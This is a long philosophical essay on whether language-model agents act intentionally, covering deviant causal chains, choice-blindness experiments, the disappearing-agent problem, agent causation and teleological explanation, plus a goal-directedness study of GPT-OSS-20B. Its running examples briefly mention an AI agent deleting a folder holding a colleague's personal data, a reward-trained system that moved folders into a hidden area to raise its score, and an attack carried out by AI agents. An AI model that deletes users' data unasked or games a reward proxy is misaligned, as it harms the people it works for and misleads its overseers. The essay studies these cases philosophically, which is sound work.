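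Chai and Railton discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself. Its developers argued that its play improved as they removed human input. Because it did not learn from human games, its moves do not imitate human moves. Language-model agents, by contrast, start from human text, even if they later learn from outcomes. But AlphaZero shows that a system trained for reward can do more than reproduce what people did.

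A sceptic could answer that the reward is only a proxy for the outcome. The system that moved folders into a hidden area had also learned from rewards on real disks. This is a good reason to doubt particular systems. But premise 2 then covers both routes that produce the outcome and routes that produce only the score, and the sceptic needs premise 3 to be true of both.

### How a route arose and how it works now

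Premise 3 rules out a route as the right way because of its origin. This needs some defence, because a mechanism can keep working after its original purpose is gone. A man may learn to type to pass an exam and years later type a love letter. He still relies on what he practised for the exam, but he writes the letter intentionally.

Yashin describes two philosophers' accounts that make a mechanism's history part of what "the right way" means. Berent Enç held that intentions should lead to results that fit their evolutionary function, which makes a deviant chain a sort of breakdown. Roloff, who builds on Ruth Millikan's work on function, requires an intention to cause a movement in the way that such intentions have caused movements in the past. The climber fails both tests, because the connection between people's intentions and their hands did not develop to make them lose their grip in a panic.

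These accounts do not support premise 3 as much as they seem to. Hearts became common because animals with hearts left more offspring, but the function of a heart is to pump blood. Similarly, a route in a network might have survived training because it raised the score, and still have the function of turning goals into commands that fit them. A deletion produced by this route would be consistent with the route's history. The garbled command would not, because nothing in training favored a route that worked by disrupting the rest of the network. Researchers have to examine a network to find out whether it contains a route with the right function, because the training objective alone does not settle this.

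### Whether every chain could be deviant

The claim that all of a model's successes are deviant is also odd. A deviant chain has to depart from a normal one, just as a forged banknote has to imitate a genuine one.

The sceptic can reply that human actions are the normal cases, so language-model behavior could all be deviant, just as all of one forger's notes can be fake as long as there are genuine notes elsewhere. This reply is coherent, but it conflicts with Keil's view that a chain deviates from the agent's own intention and not from a norm in nature. The sceptic would also have to show that human actions are caused in a relevantly different way.

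Calling all language-model behavior deviant also obscures the difference between a deletion based on comparing the folders and one caused by garbled output. If the folders' sizes changed, only a system that compares them would choose differently, and an engineer would want to know this. A sceptic could instead say that a model's outputs, like digestion, are not the sort of thing that can be an action. But that is a claim about whether the system is an agent, and it needs an argument that doesn't depend on deviance.

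### Human explanations that miss the cause

If acting required an agent to report its reasons correctly, much human behavior would not count as action either. The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Position also affected the choices of 378 people who compared four different nightgowns.

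In another study, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize pairs of words. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. On average, eight such cues doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could remember the word pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead they said, for example, that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box.

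Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an experiment that Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart for them to reach both at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords in motion. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third reported the hint. Some people had first seen a different hint, known to be useless, and all of them said it had helped.

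These studies do not measure how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected mistakes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also disputes what the stocking study shows about introspection. It argues that introspection is directed at the process of deciding, and that researchers were wrong to expect it to reveal the causes of that process.

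The shoppers chose intentionally, whoever is right about introspection. They wanted to pick the best pair, came to believe that the pair on the right was the best, and picked it for that reason. Its position affected what they believed, perhaps because, as Nisbett and Wilson suggest, they carried over a shopper's habit of looking at everything before choosing. Something that is not itself a reason can therefore help produce a person's reasons without making the choice deviant, and training could help produce a model's reasons in the same way.

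### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested self-reports about individual choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

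People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 percent, at the time. Counting those they mentioned in an interview afterwards, they noticed no more than 26 percent. In most cases they then explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as emotional, detailed and confident as explanations of real choices. Some explanations cited features that only the substituted face had, and others fitted only the face the person had chosen.

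The researchers call this choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, also found it for jam and tea. Participants chose between two samples, then tried their choice again after the experimenters secretly switched the contents. They detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

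People can also make the opposite mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports that when people got the outcome they wanted through an incorrect action, they rejected it with high confidence.

In the experiment with faces, people pointed at a face intentionally, and what they said a minute later could not change why they had pointed at it. Choice blindness is therefore evidence of false self-report, not of deviance. It counts against requiring accurate self-report for action, in people or machines. It does not show that people's reasons have no effect on their choices, and Johansson and colleagues say the experiment warrants no conclusions about the mechanisms behind it.

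### Habit and evolution

People would also fail a test that excluded every causal route shaped for a purpose other than the agent's own. Natural selection shaped the human nervous system through that system's effects on survival and reproduction. Someone who eats cake because she likes sweet food is not trying to leave more descendants, and her liking for sweet food is still her reason for eating it.

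Habits raise a similar problem. A woman who drives to work every weekday may set out for the shops on Saturday and find herself on the road to work. On Monday the same habit takes her where she wants to go, and she plausibly drives there intentionally, because she would take another road if this one were closed. A language model's trained tendencies could likewise contribute to intentional action if the model would stop following them when they no longer served its goal.

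### Brain-computer interfaces

In a brain-computer interface, a program stands between a human intention and its effect. The program is a decoder that classifies recordings of the user's brain activity and turns them into commands. Yashin imagines an advanced interface with which a user can select an icon for moving, or delete it, without performing any separate mental action first. In each of his cases, the user intends to select an image and move it into a folder:

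| Case | How the right command comes about | Yashin's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental blink | The decoder would have missed the intention, but a blink distorts the recording and it gives the right answer | Deviant |
| Two computing errors | The decoder makes a mistake, and another error inside the interface cancels it | Deviant |
| Faulty extra module | A designer has added a module that sometimes switches commands, but this time it tries and fails | Ordinary action |

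The interface is about equally effective in all three cases, and the user cannot tell them apart. The verdicts depend on how each command came about. The extra module is not part of the system that enables the user to act, so the causal chain remains ordinary when the module fails. A similar case in AI would be a safety filter that should have changed the system's delete command but failed to.

Several accounts of the right way for an intention to cause an action have trouble with these interfaces. If the user has only two commands, small changes in the intention make no difference to the result, and each command is over too quickly for the user to guide it. Accounts based on evolution don't fit either, since people designed the device. Yashin is reluctant to deny that anyone acts through such an interface, because it may be a paralysed patient's only way of affecting the world. He prefers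 accounts based on reliability, which can treat the user and the interface as one system and identify which of its pathways normally connect intentions with results.

The interfaces show that a causal route through a trained classifier is not always deviant. The decoder only has to classify recordings correctly, and the user can still act through it. But a sceptic can point to two differences from language models. Developers train a decoder to match its user's intentions, which is much closer to the purpose of acting than predicting text is. The intention also comes from a human being, whereas in a language model the same trained network would have to supply both the intention and the route from it to the command.

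### What the comparison with people establishes

A parity argument applies a test proposed for machines to people. If people act but fail the test, the test is too strict. Action therefore can't require accurate self-reports, or a history free of any purpose but the agent's own. The argument does not show that any language model acts.

A looser test can let in too many systems. Ward and colleagues define intention behaviorally, partly so that researchers can describe an AI system's intentions precisely without loaded assumptions about its mind, but a thermostat can meet their definition. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that a system meeting Fodor's conditions has at least an "F-belief", a simple kind of mental state that may lack much of what accompanies belief in people. Their working hypothesis is that language models sometimes have such states.

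A suitable test of action would lie between these extremes. It would require the goal's content to determine the command on that occasion, through a mechanism that also works in other cases. Some evidence of this kind exists for planned rhymes, but much less exists for goals such as freeing disk space.

People have long predicted one another's behavior by attributing reasons, and those predictions often succeed even when nobody is asked for an explanation. The mistakes people made about their reasons in the stocking study are surprising because they depart from this background. Language models lack this background, and researchers are still trying to find out whether reasons usually explain their behavior.

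### Differences that critics press

Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, accepts that much human behavior is automatic, such as breathing, or walking while thinking about something else, but holds that people can also act autonomously. In her view, a language model produces meaningful text only together with a user who writes suitable prompts and corrects the results, so she regards the model as a dependent part of a collaborative agent. This describes a chatbot of 2023 better than a current agent, which may carry out a long series of commands after a single request. She also discusses automated laboratories that design and run their own experiments, and leaves open whether such independence is real autonomy or only a higher level of automation. The same question applies to an agent that works for hours unattended.

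Keshet emphasizes commitment. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. People are inconsistent too, but they can usually recognize a past promise as their own and answer for it. This difference is a strong reason to doubt that a model is morally responsible. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a model acts, because the causal theory does not require agents to endorse what they do, as Davidson's example of the man who drinks paint shows.

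Shkolnikov is more concerned with where an agent's persistence comes from. He notes that in the Hugging Face attack, the task prompt supplied the objective, and the surrounding software kept the models running until a set stopping point. Even a bacterium has an internal state and biological objectives that its surroundings do not fully determine. He suggests that if a model's persistence ends when the software is removed, the objective came from outside the model.

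That test would give odd results if applied to some people. A man with severe memory loss might need his notebook to complete a plan. He would stop if someone took it away, but he acts intentionally when he follows it. If he wrote the plan himself, the objective is also his own. Likewise, if a language model stopped when its software was removed, that might show only that the agent, if there was one, was the model and its software together.

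## The disappearing agent and causation by agents

The question of which thing is the agent also matters to an objection much older than language models. The causal theory explains a woman's walk to the barber's shop by states inside her. Critics reply that this describes what happens in her but nothing she does. If her states cause the walk, she seems to be merely the place where it occurs. Philosophers call this the disappearing agent problem, a name that seems to come from a 1992 paper by David Velleman.

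### Three versions of the objection

The most sweeping version of the disappearing agent objection holds that no arrangement of events can amount to someone doing something. Melden wrote that desires can explain only "further happenings, not actions performed by agents." Thomas Nagel reached a similar conclusion by imagining the world from outside, with every event caused by earlier events or by nothing. A person's acts then seem to be events that happen without anyone doing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, such as E. J. Lowe, think deviant causal chains are only a symptom of this deeper failure. If they are right, no further condition on the chain would turn the loosening of the climber's grip into an action.

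Velleman's own complaint was narrower. Clarke points out in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”* that Velleman conceded that the standard story gives sufficient conditions for action. Velleman thought it left out the person's participation in "human action par excellence". An addict may inject heroin while knowing it would be better to resist, and someone may say after an outburst, "It was my resentment speaking, not I." Beliefs and desires cause what these people do, but they themselves seem to take little part in it.

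The third version is about competition between causes. Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, compares it with a well-known puzzle about mind and brain. Suppose someone reaches for a cup and ends up holding it. She caused this result, her wanting the cup caused it, and the firing of her neurons caused it. If one of these causes leaves no room for the others, some of the claims must be false. For agents and their states, the conflict is between four claims:

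1. For each action, mental states cause its result.
2. For each action, an agent causes its result.
3. Agents are distinct from their mental states and belong to a different level of description.
4. Distinct causes at different levels never both cause the same result.

At most three of these claims can be true. Someone who rejects claim 1 holds that only agents cause the results of actions. Someone who rejects claim 2 holds either that only the states are causes or that agents are causes of a different kind. Someone who rejects claim 3 might identify the agent with a privileged group of her states, and someone who rejects claim 4 can say that the agent and her states are both causes.

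### Replies that keep the causal theory

Claim 4 is the weakest of the four. It sounds plausible because we think of two gunmen who hit the same victim at once, and it would be strange if every action were caused that way. Karen Bennett replies that causes at different levels are not like the two gunmen. Goldman also held that an agent and her wants can both cause an act.

Clarke explains how this could work by comparing agents with ordinary objects. A wrecking ball breaks a wall, and it does so because an event involving the ball, its impact, breaks the wall. Water dissolves sugar in the same sense. In general:

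> A substance causes an event if and only if some event involving the substance causes it.

The ball remains part of this account even though its impact did the damage. Similarly, a causal theorist can say that the woman causes her walk because her intention causes it.

The formula is too broad to define action, since a man pushed into a vase also causes it to break. A definition of an agent's causing in terms of events would have to exclude both such cases and deviant chains. But Clarke notes that an agent's causing something might consist in causation by her states even if nobody can supply the definition. Similarly, a payment can consist in handing over coins or making an electronic transfer, although it would be hard to list every way of paying. Whether action is like this depends on what causation is in general. If events do all the causing when water dissolves sugar, then anyone who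 thinks people are an exception has to explain why, which Clarke considers a heavy burden.

Velleman also wanted to keep the causal theory, but he thought it needed an extra mental state to play the agent's part. Harry Frankfurt had suggested that a person identifies with a desire when she wants it to move her, but she can disown that second desire too. Velleman instead proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which adds its force to whichever motive the person sees as giving her a reason. If she asked whether to go along with this desire, she would be looking for a reason, and so would already be relying on that same desire.

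A single desire probably cannot meet all of Velleman's requirements. A desire to act for some reason or other may be impossible to give up, but it does not settle which of two motives to act on when both supply reasons. A desire to act for the best reason could settle this, but people can lose that desire and still act.

Mele objects that no desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. He also thinks Velleman misdescribes the addict, who does take part in what he does, though in a defective way, so the agent has at most shrunk rather than disappeared. For Mele, a human agent is simply a human being who acts. He seems right about the causal theory, which is supposed to explain what acting is, not what acting at one's best is. If the disk-space system lacked anything like Velleman's desire, its deletion might resemble the addict's injection, which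 is still an action.

### Agents as causes

Agent-causal theorists think that the standard story leaves out the agent and that adding more mental states will not fix this. On their view, the person, an enduring thing, causes the action, and her causing it does not consist in events within her causing it. Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, distinguished transeunt causation, in which one event causes another, from immanent causation, in which an agent causes an event. On his account, in a free action the person immanently causes an event in the brain, which then causes the movement.

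Chisholm wanted to secure moral responsibility, which he thought a person lacks if a hypnotist or a chain of earlier events produces the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* therefore includes agent causation among the main options, alongside theories on which free acts are uncaused or are caused by events that do not determine them. But Clarke notes that some current defenders of agent causation think free will is compatible with determinism.

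Later theorists gave reasons a larger role. O'Connor, in *Agent causation*, describes people as "not wholly moved movers", which allows that reasons influence them. He also holds that an action is the agent's causing of something, rather than an event that the agent causes. Deciding, for example, is causing an intention to arise in oneself. In Helen Steward's version, as Himmelreich describes it, the agent's special role is to sustain the process of acting.

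C. D. Broad raised an objection about timing. A woman who raises her arm at noon also existed at eleven. If she is the cause, and not some change in her, it is unclear why her arm went up at noon. One reply is that a thing may have a power for years but exercise it only when circumstances allow, as water dissolves sugar when somebody drops a lump in. But then an event, the dropping of the lump, explains the timing. In a 1993 paper, Clarke suggested that what an agent directly causes is her acting on some of her reasons rather than others. Her reasons would still cause her behavior, so they could explain why it happened when it did. This answers Broad, but it gives events much of the causal role that Chisholm reserved for the person.

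Davidson also objected that citing the agent as the cause explains nothing. "She caused her arm to rise" seems to tell us no more than "she raised it". O'Connor can reply that agent causation is one species of causal production, a basic notion that many philosophers already apply to events without defining it, so he may leave it undefined too. That is a fair defense of the notion, but it doesn't show that citing the agent explains what she does. A stove's heat helps explain how bad a burn is, because a hotter stove causes a worse burn, whereas "the agent did it" is equally true of everything she does. To explain why she did one thing rather than another, we have to mention her reasons. Some critics add that a thing has its powers because of its properties. If the stove burns because it is hot, they argue, then its being hot is the real cause, and causation by substances is really causation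 by events or states.

### Candidates for the agent in an AI system

A causal theorist also has to say which thing is the agent, because the theory's formula refers to the agent's states, and the desire and the belief must belong to the same thing. If one person wants more disk space and another believes that "old_exports" is leftover output, neither yet has a reason to delete it. In the disk-space example, the agent might be the weights, one running instance of the model, the instance with its software, or the character that the model presents.

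The weights are a poor candidate for the agent. They normally stay fixed during use, so no new belief about "old_exports" can form in them when the folder listing arrives. One set of weights can also serve many users at once. If the weights were the agent, a single agent might delete the folder on one machine while deciding to keep an identical folder on another.

A running instance is the model's processing of one task, from the administrator's request until the task ends. It includes the text and the stored activations, so it could contain both a goal of freeing space and a belief about the folder. People often count AI agents this way, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did, even though many of those agents presumably shared the same weights.

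But an instance may not be the enduring thing that agent-causal theorists require. Its computations can move from one chip to another, and the software can recompute the stored activations from the text. Perhaps there is only a series of events, each using the results of earlier ones. A defender could reply that human bodies also replace their matter. But a body remains one organism, and it is less obvious what remains one thing in an instance. This worry is less serious for event-causal theorists, who need only a system unified enough for its states to work together as reasons.

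The network in the instance also cannot write a command by itself, so the smallest system that writes "delete old_exports" includes the software that picks tokens. It need not include the tools that carry out the command. Davidson's queen killed the king with poison that was not part of her, and the system could similarly delete the folder by writing a command that other software runs.

Including the software that picks tokens raises a problem about chance. In Derk Pereboom's "disappearing agent" argument about free will, a person's motives for and against a decision are equally strong. Pereboom argues that if the events before the decision leave its probability at about 50 percent, nothing settles whether it occurs, so the person is not morally responsible for it. Clarke replies that the person settles the matter by making the decision.

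Suppose the disk-space system's scores give "old_exports" and "logs" equal chances, and the software draws "old_exports". If the agent is the network alone, something outside it determined which folder was deleted. If the agent includes the software, the draw happened within the agent, though it is still doubtful that a draw is a decision. Even if Clarke's reply is right, the person may have decided one way rather than the other by luck. But Pereboom is arguing about responsibility and assumes that the person makes a decision, so his argument gives no reason to deny that the deletion was an action.

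The character is the "I" in a sentence such as "I'll remove this folder." An administrator who asked who deleted the folder would probably get an answer in the character's name. But a character in a text cannot issue commands. The network's representation of the character, however, might affect the command by favouring some motives over others. That would give it something like the role Velleman assigned to the desire to act in accordance with reasons. The role would be weaker, though, because a new prompt could replace a cautious assistant with a reckless one, and Velleman was looking for a state that the agent could not disown.

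The best candidate for the agent that deleted "old_exports" is therefore the running instance together with the software that picks its tokens, because this combination can contain the goal and the belief, and it produces the command. Identifying the best candidate does not show that anything was acting.

### Powers that an artificial system might lack

This candidate easily meets the requirements of some agent-causal theories. Lowe held that all causation is fundamentally causation by substances. If so, the computer that runs the model causes the deletion as a substance, just as water dissolves sugar. But a thermostat turns on the heat in the same way. To act, a thing must exercise a capacity to act purposively, and Lowe's general claim about causation does not establish which things have that capacity.

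Other theorists hold that agents have a special power that inanimate things lack. If this power does not depend on being alive, a machine could in principle have it. But the machine's algorithm seemed to leave no causal role for a goal, and it would seem to leave none for this power either. Opponents of agent causation raise the same objection about neurons, although nobody can trace every step in a brain as engineers can in a chip.

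Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, try to show how a physical system could leave room for such a power without breaking any physical law. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and a fourth in which the agent itself determines what it does. Their model of the fourth level has these parts:

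- Several coarse descriptions of the physical system, none of which can change unless the physical state changes.
- A sequence of indices that determines how these descriptions combine, and that follows laws of its own.
- Feedback control, which adjusts the physical state to fit whatever target the higher level has set.

Higher-level changes, such as a change of desire, can then come before the physical changes they cause. Ohmura and colleagues assign the role of "I" to the processes that bring about these higher-level changes, and they think this makes agent causation compatible with causation by mental events.

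One can object that if the hardware stores the indices, a complete physical description would include them, and they would no longer be independent. A follower of Melden would also object that the "I" in this model is just another series of events. Even if both objections fail, the model describes a possible kind of system and does not show that any language model is such a system.

A third group ties agency to living things. Steward treats it as a power of animals. Barandiaran and colleagues, who are not defending agent causation, require even the simplest agents to maintain themselves through metabolism. They think bacteria qualify because a bacterium has the goal of continuing to exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the metabolism requirement rules out current artificial systems.

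The disk-space system fails Barandiaran's test because it doesn't build or repair itself. Whether that matters depends on what metabolism is supposed to contribute. If metabolism gives an organism its own goals, the objection is that the system's goals are borrowed, which the causal theory allows. If metabolism makes an organism a single thing that maintains its own boundary, the objection is more serious, because people decide where the disk-space system begins and ends.

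### Whether the objection counts specially against AI

Someone might use the disappearing agent problem to argue that language models cannot act:

1. If events inside a thing cause its behavior, the thing itself does nothing.
2. Events inside the disk-space system cause its commands.
3. Therefore, the system does nothing.

On the causal theory, premise 2 is equally true of a woman and her movements. If the argument works and the theory describes her correctly, she does not act either. Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, uses a similar result against the theory. She imagines that Jane learns everything about the electrochemical impulses involved when someone moves an arm, from an account that never mentions an organism. Jane could search these events forever without finding anybody moving an arm. Hornsby concludes that we should look for a human being rather than for an agent among inner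 events. By the same reasoning, an engineer who read every activation and found nobody deleting a folder would have learned nothing specific to AI.

A critic who denies that the system acts, but not that the woman does, needs a further premise about human beings, such as that people have a fundamental power to cause things or that only organisms can act. The whole case against AI would depend on that premise, which would need its own support. O'Connor starts from the commonsense view that we are fundamental causal agents. But people can feel in control when they are not, and a person's sense of acting could not show what a machine lacks.

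Mele's reply to the objection is nevertheless easier to give for people than for AI. Mele and Hornsby both say that the agent is the human being who acts, although Hornsby rejects the standard story that Mele defends. We already know which thing they mean. In the case of the deleted folder, we first have to argue for one candidate as the agent, and engineers could change the answer by moving part of the computation from one program to another.

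## Explaining AI behavior by goals without causes

Causal theorists and defenders of agent causation disagree about what causes an action, but both explain an action by its cause. George Wilson, G. F. Schueler and Scott Sehon reject this approach. They hold that when we say Josephine went upstairs to get her shoes, we name the goal toward which she directed her behavior, without saying what caused her legs to move. Philosophers call such explanations teleological.

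Causal theorists also explain actions by their goals. In *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, Barry (2009) describes causalism as the thesis that explanations of intentional action are both causal and teleological. On this thesis, if Josephine went upstairs to get her shoes, then her desire for them and her belief about where they were caused her to go. In *Teleological Realism*, Sehon (2005) argues that everyday explanations cite a goal rather than an earlier state that caused the behavior. He accepts that Josephine's movements have physical causes but thinks that finding them answers a different question.

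In *Interpretative Explanations*, Schueler uses a comedy routine in which Andy Griffith describes a football game as a ritual. Two groups hold short meetings, someone on each side yells out an opinion, and a fight breaks out. An observer could believe this description without being mistaken about any movement, sound or collision. Schueler concludes that no causal fact makes the football interpretation correct, since both interpretations fit the same causal facts. A causal theorist can reply that the players' intentions are among the causes of their movements, so the observer has missed some of the causes.

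### Deviance without a formula

The causal theory needs the words "in the right way" because it is an attempt to explain purpose in terms of causes. Someone who treats purpose as basic does not need them. The climber's wish caused his grip to loosen, but he didn't loosen it in order to drop anyone, so he did not act. Similarly, the system whose output broke into fragments did not produce the delete command in order to free space.

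We still need a way to tell that the climber had no such purpose, especially since he wanted to drop his partner. Sehon (2008), in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, offers a test based on blushing. Even if a red face served one of Sehon's purposes, he would still have blushed if it had served none, so his blushing is not goal-directed. Likewise, the climber's hands would have opened even if he had just realized that his partner's fall would pull him down too.

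This test is close to the sensitivity condition and has the same trouble with the man whose trembling happens to match his intention in every detail. In *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, Löhrer (2006) saw a stalemate in which causal theorists lack a causal account of deviance and teleologists have difficulty with counterfactual situations.

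Explaining actions by goals without causes also leaves the wild pigs case unresolved. A gunman shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample her to death. He fired in order to kill her, and she died, but naming his goal does not settle how closely her death had to follow his plan for him to have killed her intentionally.

### Non-causal answers to Davidson's Challenge

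Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, defends the causal theory but thinks its opponents have met Davidson's Challenge, which is to explain without causes which of an agent's reasons they acted on. Carl Ginet offers one answer. As Larry walks to Gus's shop, he intends to get a haircut by going there, but he does not intend to get a cream soda that way. The intention accompanies the walk but need not cause it.

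Researchers who adopted Ginet's answer would still have to find an intention in the AI system. They might also credit the system with reasons that made no difference to its behavior. Suppose a pattern of activations amounts to an intention to free space by deleting the folder, but removing the pattern doesn't change the command. Ginet could still count freeing space as the reason for the deletion.

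Löhrer and Sehon rely on counterfactuals instead. In their example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary has two potential reasons to eat asparagus, that it is healthy and that it is delicious. She would not have eaten it if it were unhealthy, but she would have eaten it even if it were not delicious, so she ate it for her health. Löhrer (2016) adds in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values* that a person's goal also explains how the person would have pursued it in other circumstances. Someone who goes to a café to meet friends would have gone to the cinema if meeting them had required it.

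Löhrer argues that causal theorists are no better than their opponents at finding out which reason someone acted on. They cannot observe the chain from brain states to behavior, so they too have to consider what the person would have done in other situations. This argument is weaker for language models, because researchers can intervene on a network's internal states as well as on its situation.

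Backup reasons are a problem for this approach too. In an example from Megan Fritts, which Capraru quotes, she goes to an egg stall because she is romantically interested in the person who runs it, but it seems she would have gone anyway to buy eggs for omelets. Fritts replies that the omelets were not actually motivating her, and that something else would have had to change before they did, so in the nearest situation without the stallholder she stays at home. This reply is hard to accept if the second reason would start motivating the action as soon as the first was gone, as the privacy rule might in the disk-space system.

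### What makes the counterfactuals true

Mary ate asparagus for her health, and she would have left it on her plate if it had been unhealthy. Causal theorists object that something must make this counterfactual true, and they can say that her desire for health caused her to eat. Sehon replies that her goal is enough to make it true. According to *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that teleological facts ground such counterfactuals and need no further basis.

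The reviewer objects that backup reasons also threaten this reply. Joe may turn up his radio to annoy his wife, but if she had been away, he would have turned it up anyway to scare the cat. The counterfactual then depends on all of Joe's reasons, not only on the goal he was pursuing.

Capraru raises a different question, which he calls the New Challenge. If reasons do not cause actions, why do people so often do what they have reason to do? Wilson takes it as a fundamental fact about agency that people do not even try to do things without an objective. Capraru replies that rational behavior has explanations. For example, a man who is short of sleep might eat a whole pie he had meant to share with his guests, then behave sensibly the next day because he has slept. Sehon accepts that every goal-directed act has causes, but denies that physical science will find anything those causes have in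 common. Capraru suggests that cognitive science might find a common feature even if physics does not.

He also allows that a common cause could meet the New Challenge if it produced the reason first and then the matching action. In a language model, the administrator's request might produce a pattern that represents freeing space and, by a separate route, the delete command. A causal theorist would then deny that the pattern was the system's reason. A teleologist could still say that the system deleted the folder in order to free space, as long as its behavior followed that goal when the situation changed.

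In Mele's best-known case against Sehon, a man called Norm intends to climb a ladder and fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his intention, paralyse him, and use electrical jolts to move his muscles just as he planned. They would give up control at any sign that he was changing his mind. Sehon's account seems to count the movements as Norm's action because they serve his goal, but Mele thinks Norm is not acting at all.

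Sehon argues that Norm does act, because we would hold him responsible for the shot if he had been about to squeeze a trigger. Sehon also compares him with Jane, whose paralysed finger moves when a device detects what she is about to do and a computer sends the signals. The reviewer replies that we would hold Norm responsible only if we already thought he had acted, and that one can also doubt whether Jane acts. Jane's case is convincing mainly because her device has no aims, whereas the Martians choose to cooperate.

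If Sehon is right about Norm, a system could count as deleting a folder even when a second model had inserted the command, provided the second model would have stopped as soon as the system's plans changed. Sehon gives a different verdict if the Martians start moving Norm's body before he has any thought of climbing. Norm would then be baffled to find himself on a ladder, so the goal would be a poor explanation of his behavior.

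### Sehon's method and the deleted folder

To find someone's goals, Sehon looks for a theory of the person that fits the evidence, leaves few mysteries and makes the person as rational as possible. He assesses rationality in two ways:

1. Agents act in ways that are appropriate for achieving their goals, given their circumstances, what they know and their other attitudes.
2. Agents have goals that are of value, given the same things.

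Without these principles, we could say that Josephine went upstairs to get to France, as long as we attributed strange enough beliefs to her. The principles make the shoes the obvious explanation, and we expect that she would have gone to the kitchen if she had thought the shoes were there. But if she comes back with a toy and says she never heard her father mention shoes, we conclude instead that she went for the toy.

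The first principle rules out the suggestion that the disk-space system deleted "old_exports" in order to destroy the colleague's data, because nothing in its text mentioned the data. Where the administrator has also asked it to follow the privacy rule, researchers can change the situation to find out which request explains the deletion:

| Change to the situation | If the goal is free space | If the goal is to follow the privacy rule |
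|---|---|---|
| A new disk already provides enough space | Leaves the folder | Deletes it |
| The company's lawyer says the rule does not cover this folder | Deletes it | Leaves it |
| An archive server has room for the folder, and moving it is safer than deleting it | Moves it | Deletes it |
| All the personal data is in one small file inside the folder | Deletes the folder | Deletes only the file |

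If the system deletes the whole folder in all four situations, neither goal makes sense of its behavior, and the deletion looks more like an involuntary reaction, such as a blush. If it leaves the folder only when there is enough space and the rule does not apply, it may have had both goals. It may also have acted on only one goal but would have acted on the other if the first had not applied. We cannot tell from these variations which of these happened.

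### A language-model agent in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies variations of this kind to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. The model receives a text version of a grid with walls and moves one square at a time toward a goal. The researchers tested it on ten grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, with ten attempts at each grid. They counted a move as correct if it was the best available.

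Accuracy fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest, and from 100 percent on open grids to 66.6 percent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A teleologist can use these results because they suggest that the model would have headed for the goal wherever it was.

The researchers also put keys in some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of attempts. It made few mistaken moves in these grids, but 75 percent of them were toward the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key in 67.3 percent of attempts.

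The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. A teleologist might attribute to it a false belief that the key was needed, a second goal of collecting keys, or a mere habit. Telling the model that the key does nothing would help distinguish these explanations, because a false belief should disappear but a habit might not.

The researchers also used a probe to classify the squares of the grid from the model's activations. It was about 70 percent accurate and gave them a rough map of what the model seemed to represent. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent on average would have been right on this decoded map. Sehon judges behavior by what the agent knows, so he could treat many of these moves as sensible steps by an agent with a poor map. But some of the matches could be chance, because there are only four possible moves and more than one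 is often correct. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded map.

In preliminary tests, patching changed the model's choice of move only when the researchers patched all layers at once at certain tokens. Patching single layers at the kind of token where the probes had read the map had no effect. A causal theorist therefore cannot yet say that the decoded map guided the moves. This matters less to a teleologist, who needs the map only as evidence of what the model takes the grid to be. Even so, an effect on the moves would be the best reason to treat the map as the model's own view of the grid and not just as information that a probe can extract.

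### Thermostats and lookup tables

Because the teleological method works from behavior, outsiders can apply it to a proprietary model whose activations they cannot see. But it may count too many things as agents, such as a thermostat, whose behavior suits the goal of a warm room in both actual and counterfactual situations.

Sehon says we might credit a rock with a single desire, to obey the laws of physics. The rock would always act appropriately, but it is unclear why this goal would be of value to it or to anything else. Sehon adds that an agent needs "a complex set of goals – a life". The thermostat's goal is more intelligible than the rock's, since people value warm rooms, but one goal does not make up a life. An aircraft's autopilot has several goals, such as holding its height and course, but these do not seem to make up a life either.

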